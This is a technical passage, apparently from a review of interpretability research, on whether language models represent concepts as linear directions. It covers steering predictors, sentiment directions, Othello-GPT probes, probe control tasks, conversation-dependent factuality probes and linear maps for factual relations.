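Braun found that trained classifiers separated the two classes with little or no overlap, even for behaviors that were hard to steer. This is not good evidence that the information was present in another direction, because Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 vectors used to train the classifiers. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, whatever their labels.

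Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the analysis to six newer models and 38 data sets on personas, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the difference of means divided by the total variance within the two classes:

$$\text{SNR}=\frac{\|d\|^2}{\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma_++\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma_-}$$

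Its correlation with steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82 in every model and 0.76 overall, which corresponds to 58 percent of the variance. The average cosine predicted steerability almost as well. Estimates of the dimension of the cloud of differences were much weaker predictors.

To explain the result, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial vectors that contained a known feature direction and many interfering ones. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference of means matched the true direction. They attribute steering failures to an inaccurate estimate of the direction, whereas Braun suspects that there is often no single direction to find. The artificial data cannot show which explanation is right, because they were built to contain a true direction. More examples would probably not help in either case, because Braun found that about 150 were enough for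 a stable vector in most data sets, and more would not remove contamination by other features that differ consistently between the classes.

Both studies rely on correlations and multiple-choice answers. A vector that raises the probability of the correct answer's letter may still make free-form text worse, and Bhattarai and Alhanai did not test for that.

### How much of sentiment lies along the line

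Du and colleagues measured how well a single direction fits sentiment when the content stays fixed. They had GPT-4o write positive and negative versions of 221 events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation. They covered each event in four tones for each of four audiences, giving 3,536 texts. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, they averaged the positive–negative differences for some events and tested the resulting direction on others.

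The average differences for new events had median cosines of 0.95 to 0.98 with this direction. The difference for a typical individual pair had a cosine of only 0.41 to 0.55 with it, so the direction accounted for just 17 to 30 percent of that difference's squared length.

These figures are compatible because averaging cancels what is specific to each pair, as it does for word pairs. By the same formula, the average cosine between two individual differences would be about 0.17 to 0.30, at best about the same as the 0.295 for plurals and verb endings in word2vec. Sentiment therefore has a shared direction in the same loose sense, but the differences vary too much between pairs to be a fixed shift.

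After removing the shared direction, Du and colleagues could still tell from the remainder whether a pair of texts was formal, casual, enthusiastic or restrained, with an accuracy 11 to 36 percentage points above a strict baseline from shuffled labels. When they added the tone components to Llama during generation, judges preferred the steered text as a match for the target tone in 92.8 percent of blind comparisons, and 98.7 percent of the outputs kept the requested sentiment. The change from negative to positive therefore differs somewhat between formal and casual texts. Using texts from a single model may exaggerate this difference, since GPT-4o's casual writing is probably more uniform than people's.

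### Neutral texts, mixed texts and other emotions

Tigges and colleagues found mostly neutral words in the middle of the sentiment direction in GPT-2 small, with positive and negative words concentrated at the ends. The neutral words covered a wide range of positions, so position is at best an uneven measure of sentiment strength. But for literary texts, Lyngbaek and colleagues reported in 2025 that projections onto a sentiment direction gave continuous scores in line with human judgments.

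A mixed review that praises the acting and condemns the script could land in the middle of the sentiment direction, along with a statement of the film's running time. Tigges and colleagues mention a further direction for emotionally charged words, whether positive or negative, which could tell the two apart. If $x$ is this direction and $y$ is the sentiment direction, then positive sentiment is $x+y$ and negative sentiment is $x-y$. A text with both adds up to $2x$, while a neutral text stays at zero, so they differ along $x$ but not along $y$.

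The same algebra shows that "one line from negative to positive" and "separate directions for positive and negative" can describe the same plane. Tigges and colleagues reduced the Treebank's labels to positive and negative, so their tests do not show where mixed reviews fall.

Psychologists have long described emotion along more than one dimension, usually valence (pleasant or unpleasant) and arousal (calm or excited). Du and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, by Choi and Weber and by Sun and colleagues, that map both dimensions in language models. Word meanings provide similar evidence. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built directions for 32 scales, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, each from ten pairs of antonyms. They projected 360 words onto these directions in two Llama models and compared the results with ratings from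 a survey of 1,750 Americans. The correlations ranged from just over 0.3 to above 0.8 across the scales, so a word's position along a direction reflects, to some degree, how strongly it expresses that quality.

The 32 directions were far from independent. Three principal components accounted for more than 45 percent of their variance in the smaller model and more than 33 percent in the larger one, compared with 9 percent if all the directions were perpendicular. The first component was good–bad, as in the survey. Osgood's studies also found strong–weak and active–passive dimensions, and active–passive resembles arousal. The models' second and third components did not individually match the survey's, but the three components together spanned a similar space. This is good evidence that good–bad is only one of several shared dimensions, but weaker evidence for a distinct arousal direction.

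Because the directions overlap, steering along one also shifts the model along others. When Kozlowski and Boutyline pushed the vector for a word such as "piano" toward "beautiful", the model also became more likely to call it "soft". Across pairs of scales, these side effects grew with the cosine between the directions. This is expected from the geometry, since a step of length $\alpha$ along one direction changes the projection onto another by $\alpha$ times their cosine. The side effects are not obviously a fault, because people also tend to rate the same things as beautiful and soft, and a model that changed one rating without the other would match human associations less well.

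## Othello squares and the choice of values

Each square on an Othello board is empty or holds a black or a white disc, and the rules of the game determine which, whereas the place of a mixed film review on a line from negative to positive is uncertain. Othello is therefore well suited to studying what happens to a concept direction when the concept has three values, and how much the result depends on choosing the right three.

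### A model that has seen only moves

Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, with four discs already in the center. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own color, and the trapped discs then change color. Since a disc can change color many times, a list of moves shows which squares are occupied but not who holds them.

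In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue such lists. It has eight layers, vectors of 512 coordinates and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. Its training data was 20 million games of random legal moves, without the rules or any description of the board. In new games, the move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorized games can't explain this, because the error rate was only 0.02 percent when Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and trained the model again.

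A model could predict legal moves by working out the state of the board, or it could rely on a large collection of shortcuts. To find out which, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's inner vectors. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20 percent at every layer, not much better than the 27 percent on an untrained network. For probes with one hidden layer, the error rate fell to 1.7 percent at the model's seventh layer, but never below 25 percent on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, but not linearly.

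### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the same model and changed the labels. Black discs counted as "mine" when black was to move and as "yours" when white was to move, and the reverse for white discs. The probes' accuracy, in percent, was:

| Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
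| Linear: black, white, empty | 74.8 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Nonlinear: black, white, empty | 88.6 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 94.8 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

A little algebra explains how both sets of results can come from one representation. Let $o$ be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opposing disc, and let $t$ be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black exactly when $o\,t = 1$. So black discs sit at the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white discs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A linear probe computes

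$$w_1 o + w_2 t + b$$

A linear probe's two scores for black discs add up to $2b$, and so do its two scores for white discs. The black scores therefore cannot both be positive while the white scores are both negative. A nonlinear probe can multiply $o$ by $t$, so it may compute a color that the model itself never computes.

The linear probes for black and white were right 75 percent of the time, and had apparently learned little more than which squares were empty. After $k$ moves, $k+4$ squares are occupied, an average of about 53 percent of the board over a full game. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed black or white at random for the rest would be right about 73 percent of the time.

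The values "mine" and "yours" also suit the model's task better than "black" and "white". A move is legal if it traps the opponent's discs, and *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that this rule is the same for both players when stated in terms of mine and yours. With black and white, the model would need two versions of every rule. Nanda and colleagues also found part of the mechanism for distinguishing mine from yours. Some attention heads attend only to one player's earlier moves and others only to the other player's, alternating as the turn changes.

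Intervening on the model gave further evidence for the relabeling. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's vectors to the model's activations to change the state of one square, much as in the sentiment experiments. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves missed as errors. The model averaged 2.72 errors without the intervention. Flipping a disc by adding a vector reduced this to 0.10, slightly fewer than the 0.12 that Li and colleagues had achieved with a more complicated method based on the nonlinear probe. Erasing a disc with the "empty" vector left 0.02 errors. The intervention required changes at several layers, perhaps because information about the old board was still available to later layers.

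The model may not rely only on the board to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. A cruder rule may be enough when most squares are full. But interventions late in the game still worked, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99, so the model still uses the board at that stage.

Later work supports the same reading. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer fairly well from short rules about which squares were "mine", "yours", empty or recently changed. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven other language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and concluded that all seven learned the board's layout.

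### Three scores, two directions

A probe for two values needs one direction. For $K$ values, a linear probe computes one score per value from the representation $h$,

$$s_k = w_k\cdot h + b_k$$

and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax. The odds between two values then depend only on a difference:

$$\log\frac{P(k\mid h)}{P(j\mid h)} = (w_k-w_j)\cdot h + (b_k-b_j)$$

Adding the same vector to every $w_k$ changes no probability, as with a language model's output vectors. Only the differences between the vectors matter, and they can all be computed from the $K-1$ differences $w_2-w_1,\dots,w_K-w_1$. So $K$ values need at most $K-1$ independent directions, and an Othello square, which has three possible values, needs at most two.

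Suppose a probe has the vectors (3, 1) for mine, (1, 1) for yours and (2, 4) for empty. Subtracting their average, (2, 2), gives (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (0, 2). This doesn't change the probe's predictions, but it changes the cosine between the vectors for mine and yours from 0.89 to 0. The angle between two values' vectors is therefore meaningful only after choosing the offset added to all the vectors. The differences between the vectors don't depend on that offset. The vector from yours to mine is (2, 0) in both versions, and the vector from the midpoint of the two to empty is (0, 3).

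Sometimes fewer than $K-1$ directions are enough. For example, negative, neutral and positive could lie on one line, with the scores $-x$, 1 and $x$ for a text at position $x$. Neutral scores highest when $x$ is between −1 and 1. This depends on the constant 1, because if the neutral score were 0, one of the other two would always be at least as high.

In Othello-GPT, two directions per square seem to contain everything a linear probe can find about that square. Singh and colleagues trained a probe that was 99.4 percent accurate on the vectors after layer 5, then removed the plane spanned by its two differences and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe was 33 percent accurate, no better than a random guess among three values. The removal was much more complete than for gender in word2vec, where a classifier could still recover gender stereotypes after Bolukbasi and colleagues'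 method had removed the gender direction.

The directions differ from square to square, and a separate probe for each square treats them as unrelated. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested whether they have a common structure. Their probe has one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each value, and scores every combination as

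$$r_s^\top B(h)\, f_c$$

where $B(h)$ is a matrix that depends linearly on the representation. With 52 numbers per square and two per value, it was as accurate as the separate probes, at 99 percent, with 57.5 percent of their parameters. A slightly larger version also reproduced the separate probes' directions almost exactly, after subtraction of the common offset. One of the two dimensions for values separates empty from occupied squares, and the other separates the two players.

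Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg also report that the probe needs at least two dimensions for the values. This follows from their formula, which has no constants $b_k$, so the middle value on a single line could never get the highest score. The savings in parameters are better evidence of shared structure, because the method doesn't guarantee that 64 squares can share one set of value vectors.

### How much a probe can learn by itself

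If a nonlinear probe is flexible enough, its accuracy may reflect what it learned from the labels more than what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this by giving the probe a second task that the representation can help with only by identifying the input.

Their example is labeling words as nouns, verbs and so on, with 45 possible labels. For the control task, they assign every word in the vocabulary a random label and keep it fixed wherever the word appears. A probe can do well only by memorizing the list. They call the difference between its accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity. Using vectors from ELMo, a language model from 2018, they found:

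| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The second probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 points on the random one, so its success on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Limiting its hidden layer to 10 units, however, raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

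Even the linear probe memorized a good deal, so linearity alone does not prevent memorization. The control task also has faults. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control task. The best probe for the control task only memorizes, which may reveal little about how a probe would learn grammar.

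A control task should preserve any shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting a vector from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could exploit position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among vectors from the same position, and all 50 probes at the main layers outperform it.

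One shortcut for predicting the colors on an Othello board is to remember who placed each disc and ignore the flips. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers on only this information, without access to Othello-GPT. When squares were labeled black or white, the classifiers got 80 percent right, while linear probes on the model's vectors got 74 percent. When squares were labeled mine or yours, the classifiers got 81 percent right and the linear probe got 99 percent. The mine-or-yours probe closed about nine tenths of the gap between the shortcut and a perfect score, which it could only have done by using information about flips.

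Garg's nonlinear probe for black and white reached 89 percent, compared with 98 percent in the earlier papers, but Garg trained it on fewer positions, about 4,700 per square. The linear probe for mine and yours needed no more positions than that, as one would expect if the nonlinear probe had to learn the multiplication itself.

### A hypothesis that is hard to refute

If researchers have enough freedom to redefine concepts, no result would count against the linear representation hypothesis. The Othello result raises this concern because a linear probe failed, but the hypothesis still held after researchers redefined the concept. Nanda and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a hypothetical model that computes gravity has a neuron equal to the square of a distance. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the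 quantity in Newton's law.

The new values in the Othello case are justified because they came from the rules of the game and led to further predictions, about interventions and attention heads, that turned out to be right. The general hypothesis has no such safeguard. In their survey, Lee and colleagues examine its strong and weak versions, which Lewis Smith distinguished in 2024. The strong version covers all the features a network uses, so a single exception refutes it, and the circular representations of weekdays and months appear to be one. No exception can refute the weak version, because it covers only some features and its defenders can always reply that the exception isn't one of them. New models also keep replacing the ones that researchers have tested, and a concept represented as a direction in one model may not be represented that way in the next.

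Lee and colleagues propose to replace the general hypothesis with specific ones. A claim should name a model $M$, a location $l$ in it, a feature $f$ and a distribution of data $D$. If $h(x)$ is the model's vector for input $x$ at that location and $y_f(x)$ is the correct value of the feature, the model represents the feature linearly when some matrix $W$ and vector $b$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\ell_f\big(W h(x)+b,\; y_f(x)\big)\big]\le \varepsilon$$

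Here $\ell_f$ measures the error of a prediction and $\varepsilon$ is the largest average error allowed. That the model uses the representation is a separate claim, and showing it requires an intervention that changes the output in the way a change in the feature should.

With random games and a tolerance of 2 percent, mine–yours–empty passes from the third layer of Othello-GPT onward, and black–white–empty fails at every layer. Either result could have been different. But the results depend heavily on the tolerance. At 30 percent, black–white–empty also passes, both in Othello-GPT and in the untrained network of Li and colleagues. The definition would be stronger if it also required each claim to include a baseline that the probe has to beat, such as Garg's shortcut.

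### Theory at the last layer, directions in the middle

The theorems of Park and colleagues cover only the last layer, but in experiments the middle layers usually do best. Lee and colleagues also found that most of the nonlinear representations in the studies they surveyed were at the last layer, where theory favors linear ones.

Othello-GPT partly fits the pattern. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes had their lowest error rate, 1.7 percent, at layer 7, and it rose to 4.6 percent at layer 8. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a study of rule violations in the game, takes its vectors from layer 5 because accuracy is high there.

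Part of the explanation may be that the two kinds of work concern different concepts. The theorems are about differences between possible next words, such as "king" and "queen". Probes usually test for properties of the input, such as the state of a square. Once the model has computed which moves are legal, its last layer no longer needs information about the board. This would explain why the information fades by the last layer, but not why it takes the form of directions in the middle layers.

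Comparisons between layers also need care, because a probe's accuracy depends on what it can exploit at each layer. In ELMo, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate at the first layer than at the second (97.2 percent versus 96.6) but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). It may have been more accurate at the first layer only because individual words were easier to recognize there.

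### A direction that changes sides

The choice of data can hide a wrong choice of values. Suppose someone trained a probe for black and white only on positions with black to move. It would be almost perfect on those positions, because black is then always "mine". With white to move, it would call nearly every black disc white and nearly every white disc black.

Something similar happens in conversations with a language model. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for a direction that separates factual from nonfactual answers in Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, supplied each possible answer in turn, and trained a linear probe on the vector for the word "yes" or "no". The probe separated the two kinds of answer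 cleanly. Then they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers. After that, the probe scored false answers to new questions as more factual than true ones.

This probe might have detected the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the factual one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day questions to the training data, with the true answers still labeled as factual. The new direction worked on opposite-day questions but failed in two longer conversations, one about whether the model was conscious and one about the spiritual power of chakras. By the end of each, the probe's classifications had reversed for questions about the topic but mostly stayed the same for general science questions. The model's own answers also changed. It got 78 percent of the chakra questions right without the conversation and none after it.

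Both conversations were transcripts that Lampinen and colleagues had pasted in from elsewhere, although a real conversation with Gemma about consciousness had much the same effect. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the verdicts changed back and forth as the speaker changed. Science fiction stories on similar themes changed the verdicts much less. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representation follows the role the model is playing. "Factual" would then depend on the speaker, much as "mine" depends on the player. They haven't identified the mechanism, and they tested only a few conversations. The effect was somewhat weaker in a model with 12 billion parameters and almost absent in one with 4 billion.

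The effect of steering can also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues tested this with another direction, taken from the token just before the answer, that normally pushes the model toward "yes". Adding it after the chakra conversation pushed the model toward "no" on questions about chakras, though it still worked as intended after the conversation about consciousness. A steering vector that works in one long conversation therefore may not work the same way in another.

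## Country and capital: a relation as a linear map

An Othello square has only three possible values, but the question "what is the capital?" has a different answer for every country. A fact of this kind links a subject (France) to an object (Paris) through a relation (capital). The simplest geometric account of the relation is a fixed shift, a single vector that leads from every country to its capital:

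$$\text{Paris}-\text{France}=\text{Warsaw}-\text{Poland}$$

Rearranging gives Warsaw − Paris = Poland − France, so the capital vectors must have exactly the same arrangement as the country vectors, shifted to another place. Relations in which several subjects share an object cannot meet this condition. Mexico and Argentina both have Spanish as their main language, so a fixed shift from country to language could be exact for both only if their vectors were identical.

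An affine map is more flexible. It multiplies the subject's vector $s$ by a matrix $W$ and then adds a vector $b$ to get the object's vector $o$:

$$o\approx W s+b$$

The fixed shift is the special case in which $W$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. Other matrices can stretch, flip or mix the coordinates. They can also discard some coordinates, which is how Mexico and Argentina could end up at the same point.

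### Four countries that no shift can fit

The vectors below are invented.

| Country | Vector | Capital | Vector | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | (1, 1) | Paris | (3, 4) | (2, 3) |
| Poland | (3, 1) | Warsaw | (7, 4) | (4, 3) |
| Japan | (1, 4) | Tokyo | (3, 1) | (2, −3) |
| Peru | (3, 4) | Lima | (7, 1) | (4, −3) |

One affine map fits all four pairs exactly:

$$o=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}s+\begin{pmatrix}1\\5\end{pmatrix}$$

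The best single shift is the average difference, (3, 0). It moves France to (4, 1), where the nearest capital is Tokyo, and Japan to (4, 4), where the nearest is Paris. Poland ends up nearest to Lima and Peru nearest to Warsaw, so the shift gives all four countries the wrong capital.

A good fit alone proves little, however. In two dimensions, an affine map can take any three points that are not on a line to any other three points, so only the fourth country tests it. In 4,096 dimensions, $W$ and $b$ contain almost 17 million free parameters, and some affine map will almost always fit two dozen countries, even with their capitals shuffled. The map therefore has to be tested on countries that were not used to fit it.

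### Taking the map from the model's own derivatives

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, obtained $W$ and $b$ without fitting them to the answers. They worked mainly with GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. Given "Miles Davis plays the", the model predicts "trumpet". They took $s$ from the last token of "Miles Davis" at an early or middle layer, and $o$ from the final layer, just before the model predicts the next word. If the rest of the prompt stays the same, everything the model computes between $s$ and $o$ is a function $F$, with $o=F(s)$.

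$F$ is not linear, but any smooth function is nearly linear close to a given point. Its Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives, which records how much each output coordinate changes when each input coordinate changes slightly. Near a subject $s_i$,

$$F(s)\approx F(s_i)+J_i\,(s-s_i)$$

Hernandez and colleagues computed this approximation at eight example subjects and averaged:

$$W=\operatorname{mean}_i J_i,\qquad b=\operatorname{mean}_i\big[F(s_i)-J_i s_i\big]$$

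In one dimension, let $F(s)=s^2$ and take the examples 1 and 3. The tangent lines there have slopes 2 and 6, which average to $W=4$, and intercepts −1 and −9, which average to $b=-5$. At the new point 2, the map gives 3 instead of 4. The method works well only if the slope is similar for all subjects of a relation, that is, if the model computes the relation linearly.

The averaged slopes were too shallow. In four relations that Hernandez and colleagues checked, the model's output changed 2.5 to 4.3 times as much from one subject to another as $W$ implied. They therefore multiplied $W$ by 2.25 for every relation to predict GPT-J's answers.

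### Which relations pass

Two scores measure how good a map is. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model predict the same word. Causality tests whether the map can be used to change the answer. To turn one object $o$ into another, $o'$, the required change in the subject is

$$\Delta s=W^{-1}(o'-o)$$

In the example with four countries, Warsaw − Paris is (4, 0). $W^{-1}$ halves the first coordinate, which gives (2, 0), and adding this to the vector for France gives (3, 1), the vector for Poland. In GPT-J, an exact inverse would greatly magnify the directions that $W$ shrinks almost to zero, so Hernandez and colleagues inverted $W$ only along its strongest directions. They counted an edit as a success if the model's top prediction became the new object.

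They tested 47 relations, using only facts that the model already answered correctly. These are some of the results for GPT-J, in percent:

| Relation | Distinct answers | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb, past tense | 76 | 95 | 97 |
| Country, largest city | 24 | 92 | 99 |
| Country, capital | 24 | 88 | 99 |
| Athlete, sport | 5 | 76 | 94 |
| Country, currency | 23 | 58 | 98 |
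| Star, constellation | 31 | 41 | 27 |
| Pokémon, evolution | 44 | 15 | 25 |
| Person, father | 968 | 7 | 28 |
| Company, CEO | 287 | 6 | 31 |

In 48 percent of the relations, the map matched the model for a majority of subjects. It failed almost completely for company CEOs, although GPT-J could name dozens of them. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there are too many names of people and companies for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer. That can't be the whole explanation, because the map also fails for Pokémon evolutions, which have fewer possible answers than past tenses.

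Causality is usually higher than faithfulness. This may be partly because an edit only requires the map to get the difference between two subjects right, and $b$ cancels in that difference. Hernandez and colleagues also chose the layer and the number of inverted directions that gave each relation its best causality score. Both tests check only the first token of an answer, which makes some relations look easier than they are. For example, many answers about where people studied begin with "University".

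The maps can also recover facts that the model does not output. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked for a third repetition. The model's top prediction was the true answer in 2 percent of cases, compared with 54 percent when they applied the relation's map to the vector for the subject, such as England.

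### Is the matrix necessary?

Hernandez and colleagues also tried adding a fixed shift, the average of $o-s$, to each new subject, but this was much less faithful than the affine map. However, $s$ comes from an earlier layer than $o$, and the two layers may represent the same information in different coordinates, which a matrix can convert between but a shift cannot. So the result does not rule out a fixed shift between countries and capitals within one layer, where Park and colleagues had found a shared direction among output vectors.

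For some relations, the added vector matters little. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports that $W$ alone does nearly as well as the full affine map on changes of word form in GPT-J and Llama-7B.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, tested what $Ws$ and $b$ each contribute by exchanging them between relations. They used OLMo-3-7B, a recent open model, and 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The map for capitals gave the correct capital for 12 of the 22 countries. It still gave 12 correct capitals when they replaced its $Ws$ with the one from the map for largest cities, but none when they used $b$ alone. When they put the $Ws$ from the capital map into the largest-city map, the number of correct largest cities fell from 12 to 8.

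In this case, $b$ mostly determines which relation to answer and $Ws$ determines which country the answer is about. If the two relations had exactly the same $W$, then for every country

$$o_{\text{capital}}-o_{\text{largest city}}=b_{\text{capital}}-b_{\text{largest city}}$$

which is a fixed shift again, this time between two answers about the same country. The numbers are small, but a larger comparison points the same way. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied the map for each relation to the subjects of every other relation. They found that the maps extract broad properties. The map from a capital to its country and the map from a dish to its country, for example, both extract "country of". The maps therefore generalize only to relations with similar meanings, and a whole collection of them can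 be compressed heavily with little loss of accuracy.

If maps for different relations have so much in common, their success may depend mainly on the subject's vector. To test this, Rohweder and colleagues computed derivatives for the prompt "X is known for", which contains no relation, and checked how highly the result ranked the model's answer to each relation. These ranks correlated with faithfulness at 0.74 across 28 relations, and at 0.43 to 0.69 in six other models. A capital is among the things a country brings to mind, but a person's father usually isn't, and faithfulness in the first model was 87.5 percent for capitals and 7.5 percent for fathers. These figures are close to those for GPT-J three years earlier. The correlation doesn't hold when a relation has very few possible answers. For example, people are rarely "known for" their gender, but the map from names to genders works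 well because there are only two words to choose from.

The effect of the question's wording is less clear. Hernandez and colleagues tried four phrasings of the question about capitals, and faithfulness stayed between 84 and 87 percent. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) used a different probe, which compares whole probability distributions and avoids derivatives. They found that linearity varies across models and layers, and that rewording the relation affects some models more than others. They tested a formal definition by Marconato and colleagues, whose "all or none" theorem also covers relations.

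### Adding a vector in the feed-forward layers

The maps describe the result of many layers of computation, but not how the layers produce it. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found steps inside the model that resemble a fixed shift. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector. This output comes partly from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and partly from a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. Merullo and colleagues compared the running vector at every layer with the model's output vectors to see which word the model would predict if it stopped there.

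A prompt to the 24-layer model GPT2-Medium contained one example of a country and its capital, followed by a question about the capital of Poland. From layer 15 to layer 18, the most likely word was "Poland". At layer 19 it changed to "Warsaw", mostly because of the vector that the feed-forward network added.

They then inserted this vector into a meaningless, repeating list of words that included "China". Although the list never mentioned capitals, the top prediction changed from "China" to "Beijing". Similar vectors, each taken from a single prompt, changed lowercase words to uppercase and verbs to the past tense. The intended word became the top prediction in 53.5 percent of cases for uppercase, 21.3 percent for capitals and 7.8 percent for past tenses. Even when the intended word did not reach the top, it usually rose in the ranking. On average, capitals rose from about 10th place to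 3rd.

This is weaker evidence for parallel differences than it seems, for the same reason that a correct word analogy is. If the added vector raises the scores of all capitals about equally, "Beijing" gets the highest score as long as the running vector for China is more similar to "Beijing" than to "Warsaw" or "Lima". Some of the errors fit this explanation, such as "Vienna" for the capital of Armenia.

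Merullo and colleagues found no sign of the mechanism in relations that are not one-to-one, such as country to language, which a fixed shift could not capture exactly. The mechanism also disappeared when the prompt already contained the answer. In those cases, removing feed-forward networks from the upper layers did much less harm, which suggests that the model uses attention to copy the answer from the prompt. In GPT-J, the method worked well for uppercasing words but only weakly for capital cities and past tenses.

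This kind of arithmetic is difficult partly because a model's vectors contain much besides meaning, such as a word's spelling. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) argues that the arithmetic works well only in the part of the space that represents meaning. Projecting vectors onto that part and then adding a shift is an affine map, with the projection as $W$.

### How often the facts appear in training

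None of this explains why only some relations become linear during training. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) compared the quality of the maps for about two dozen factual relations with how often each subject and its object, such as "France" and "Paris", appeared in the same training sequence. They used GPT-J and two versions of OLMo, whose developers publish the training data and intermediate versions of the models.

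The average count for a relation had a correlation of 0.82 with causality, higher than the count for subjects alone (0.66) or objects alone (0.59). Above a certain count, the average causality was more than 90 percent:

| Model | Co-occurrences per pair |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6B) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

The larger models seem to need fewer examples, though three models are too few to be sure. The threshold also held for early training checkpoints of OLMo. A relation with enough co-occurrences in the first 41 billion tokens already had a good map at that point, although training continued to 2 trillion.

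Some relations below the frequency threshold also had good linear maps, so high frequency is not a requirement. A model can also answer correctly without a good linear map. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84 percent of stars, but edits with the map succeeded only 44 percent of the time. On average, a star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times in the training text. How the model recalls such facts is an open question.

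Because linearity and frequency are related, one can try to use a model's maps to estimate how often an object appeared in its training text. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression model on the map scores and tested it on relations left out of its training data. Its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count about 70 percent of the time. When they fitted it to OLMo and applied it to GPT-J, its estimates were that close for 65 percent of objects, compared with 42 percent using only the language model's probabilities and accuracy, and 31 percent from always guessing the average.

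Estimates for individual facts can be far off. "Princess Diana" appeared 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text. The regression estimated 5,826 from the fact that she was Prince William's mother, and 131 from the fact that she was Prince Harry's mother. For OLMo, estimates of how often a subject and object appeared *together* were barely better than guessing the average.

Merullo and colleagues note that the link between frequency and linearity is a correlation. Relations with frequent pairs also tend to have famous subjects and few possible answers, and these traits could explain the linearity instead. Results from early versions of OLMo rule out the explanation that good maps simply require a long training run, but they don't separate the effect of frequency from the effect of relation type. Separating them would require training two models on text that differs only in how often certain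 facts appear, which Merullo and colleagues considered too expensive. In OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.46 between faithfulness and co-occurrence, compared with 0.57 between faithfulness and the frequency of the object alone. They used a different score and set of relations, so their figures are not directly comparable with Merullo and colleagues', but counting pairs may not always predict faithfulness better than counting objects.

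### Why training could favor parallel differences

The two most relevant theories suggest possible causes, but they concern a shared direction for a concept with two values, not a general matrix $W$. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) assume that a list of yes-or-no concepts determines each next word, and that each combination of values has its own word. A context fixes some values and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open.

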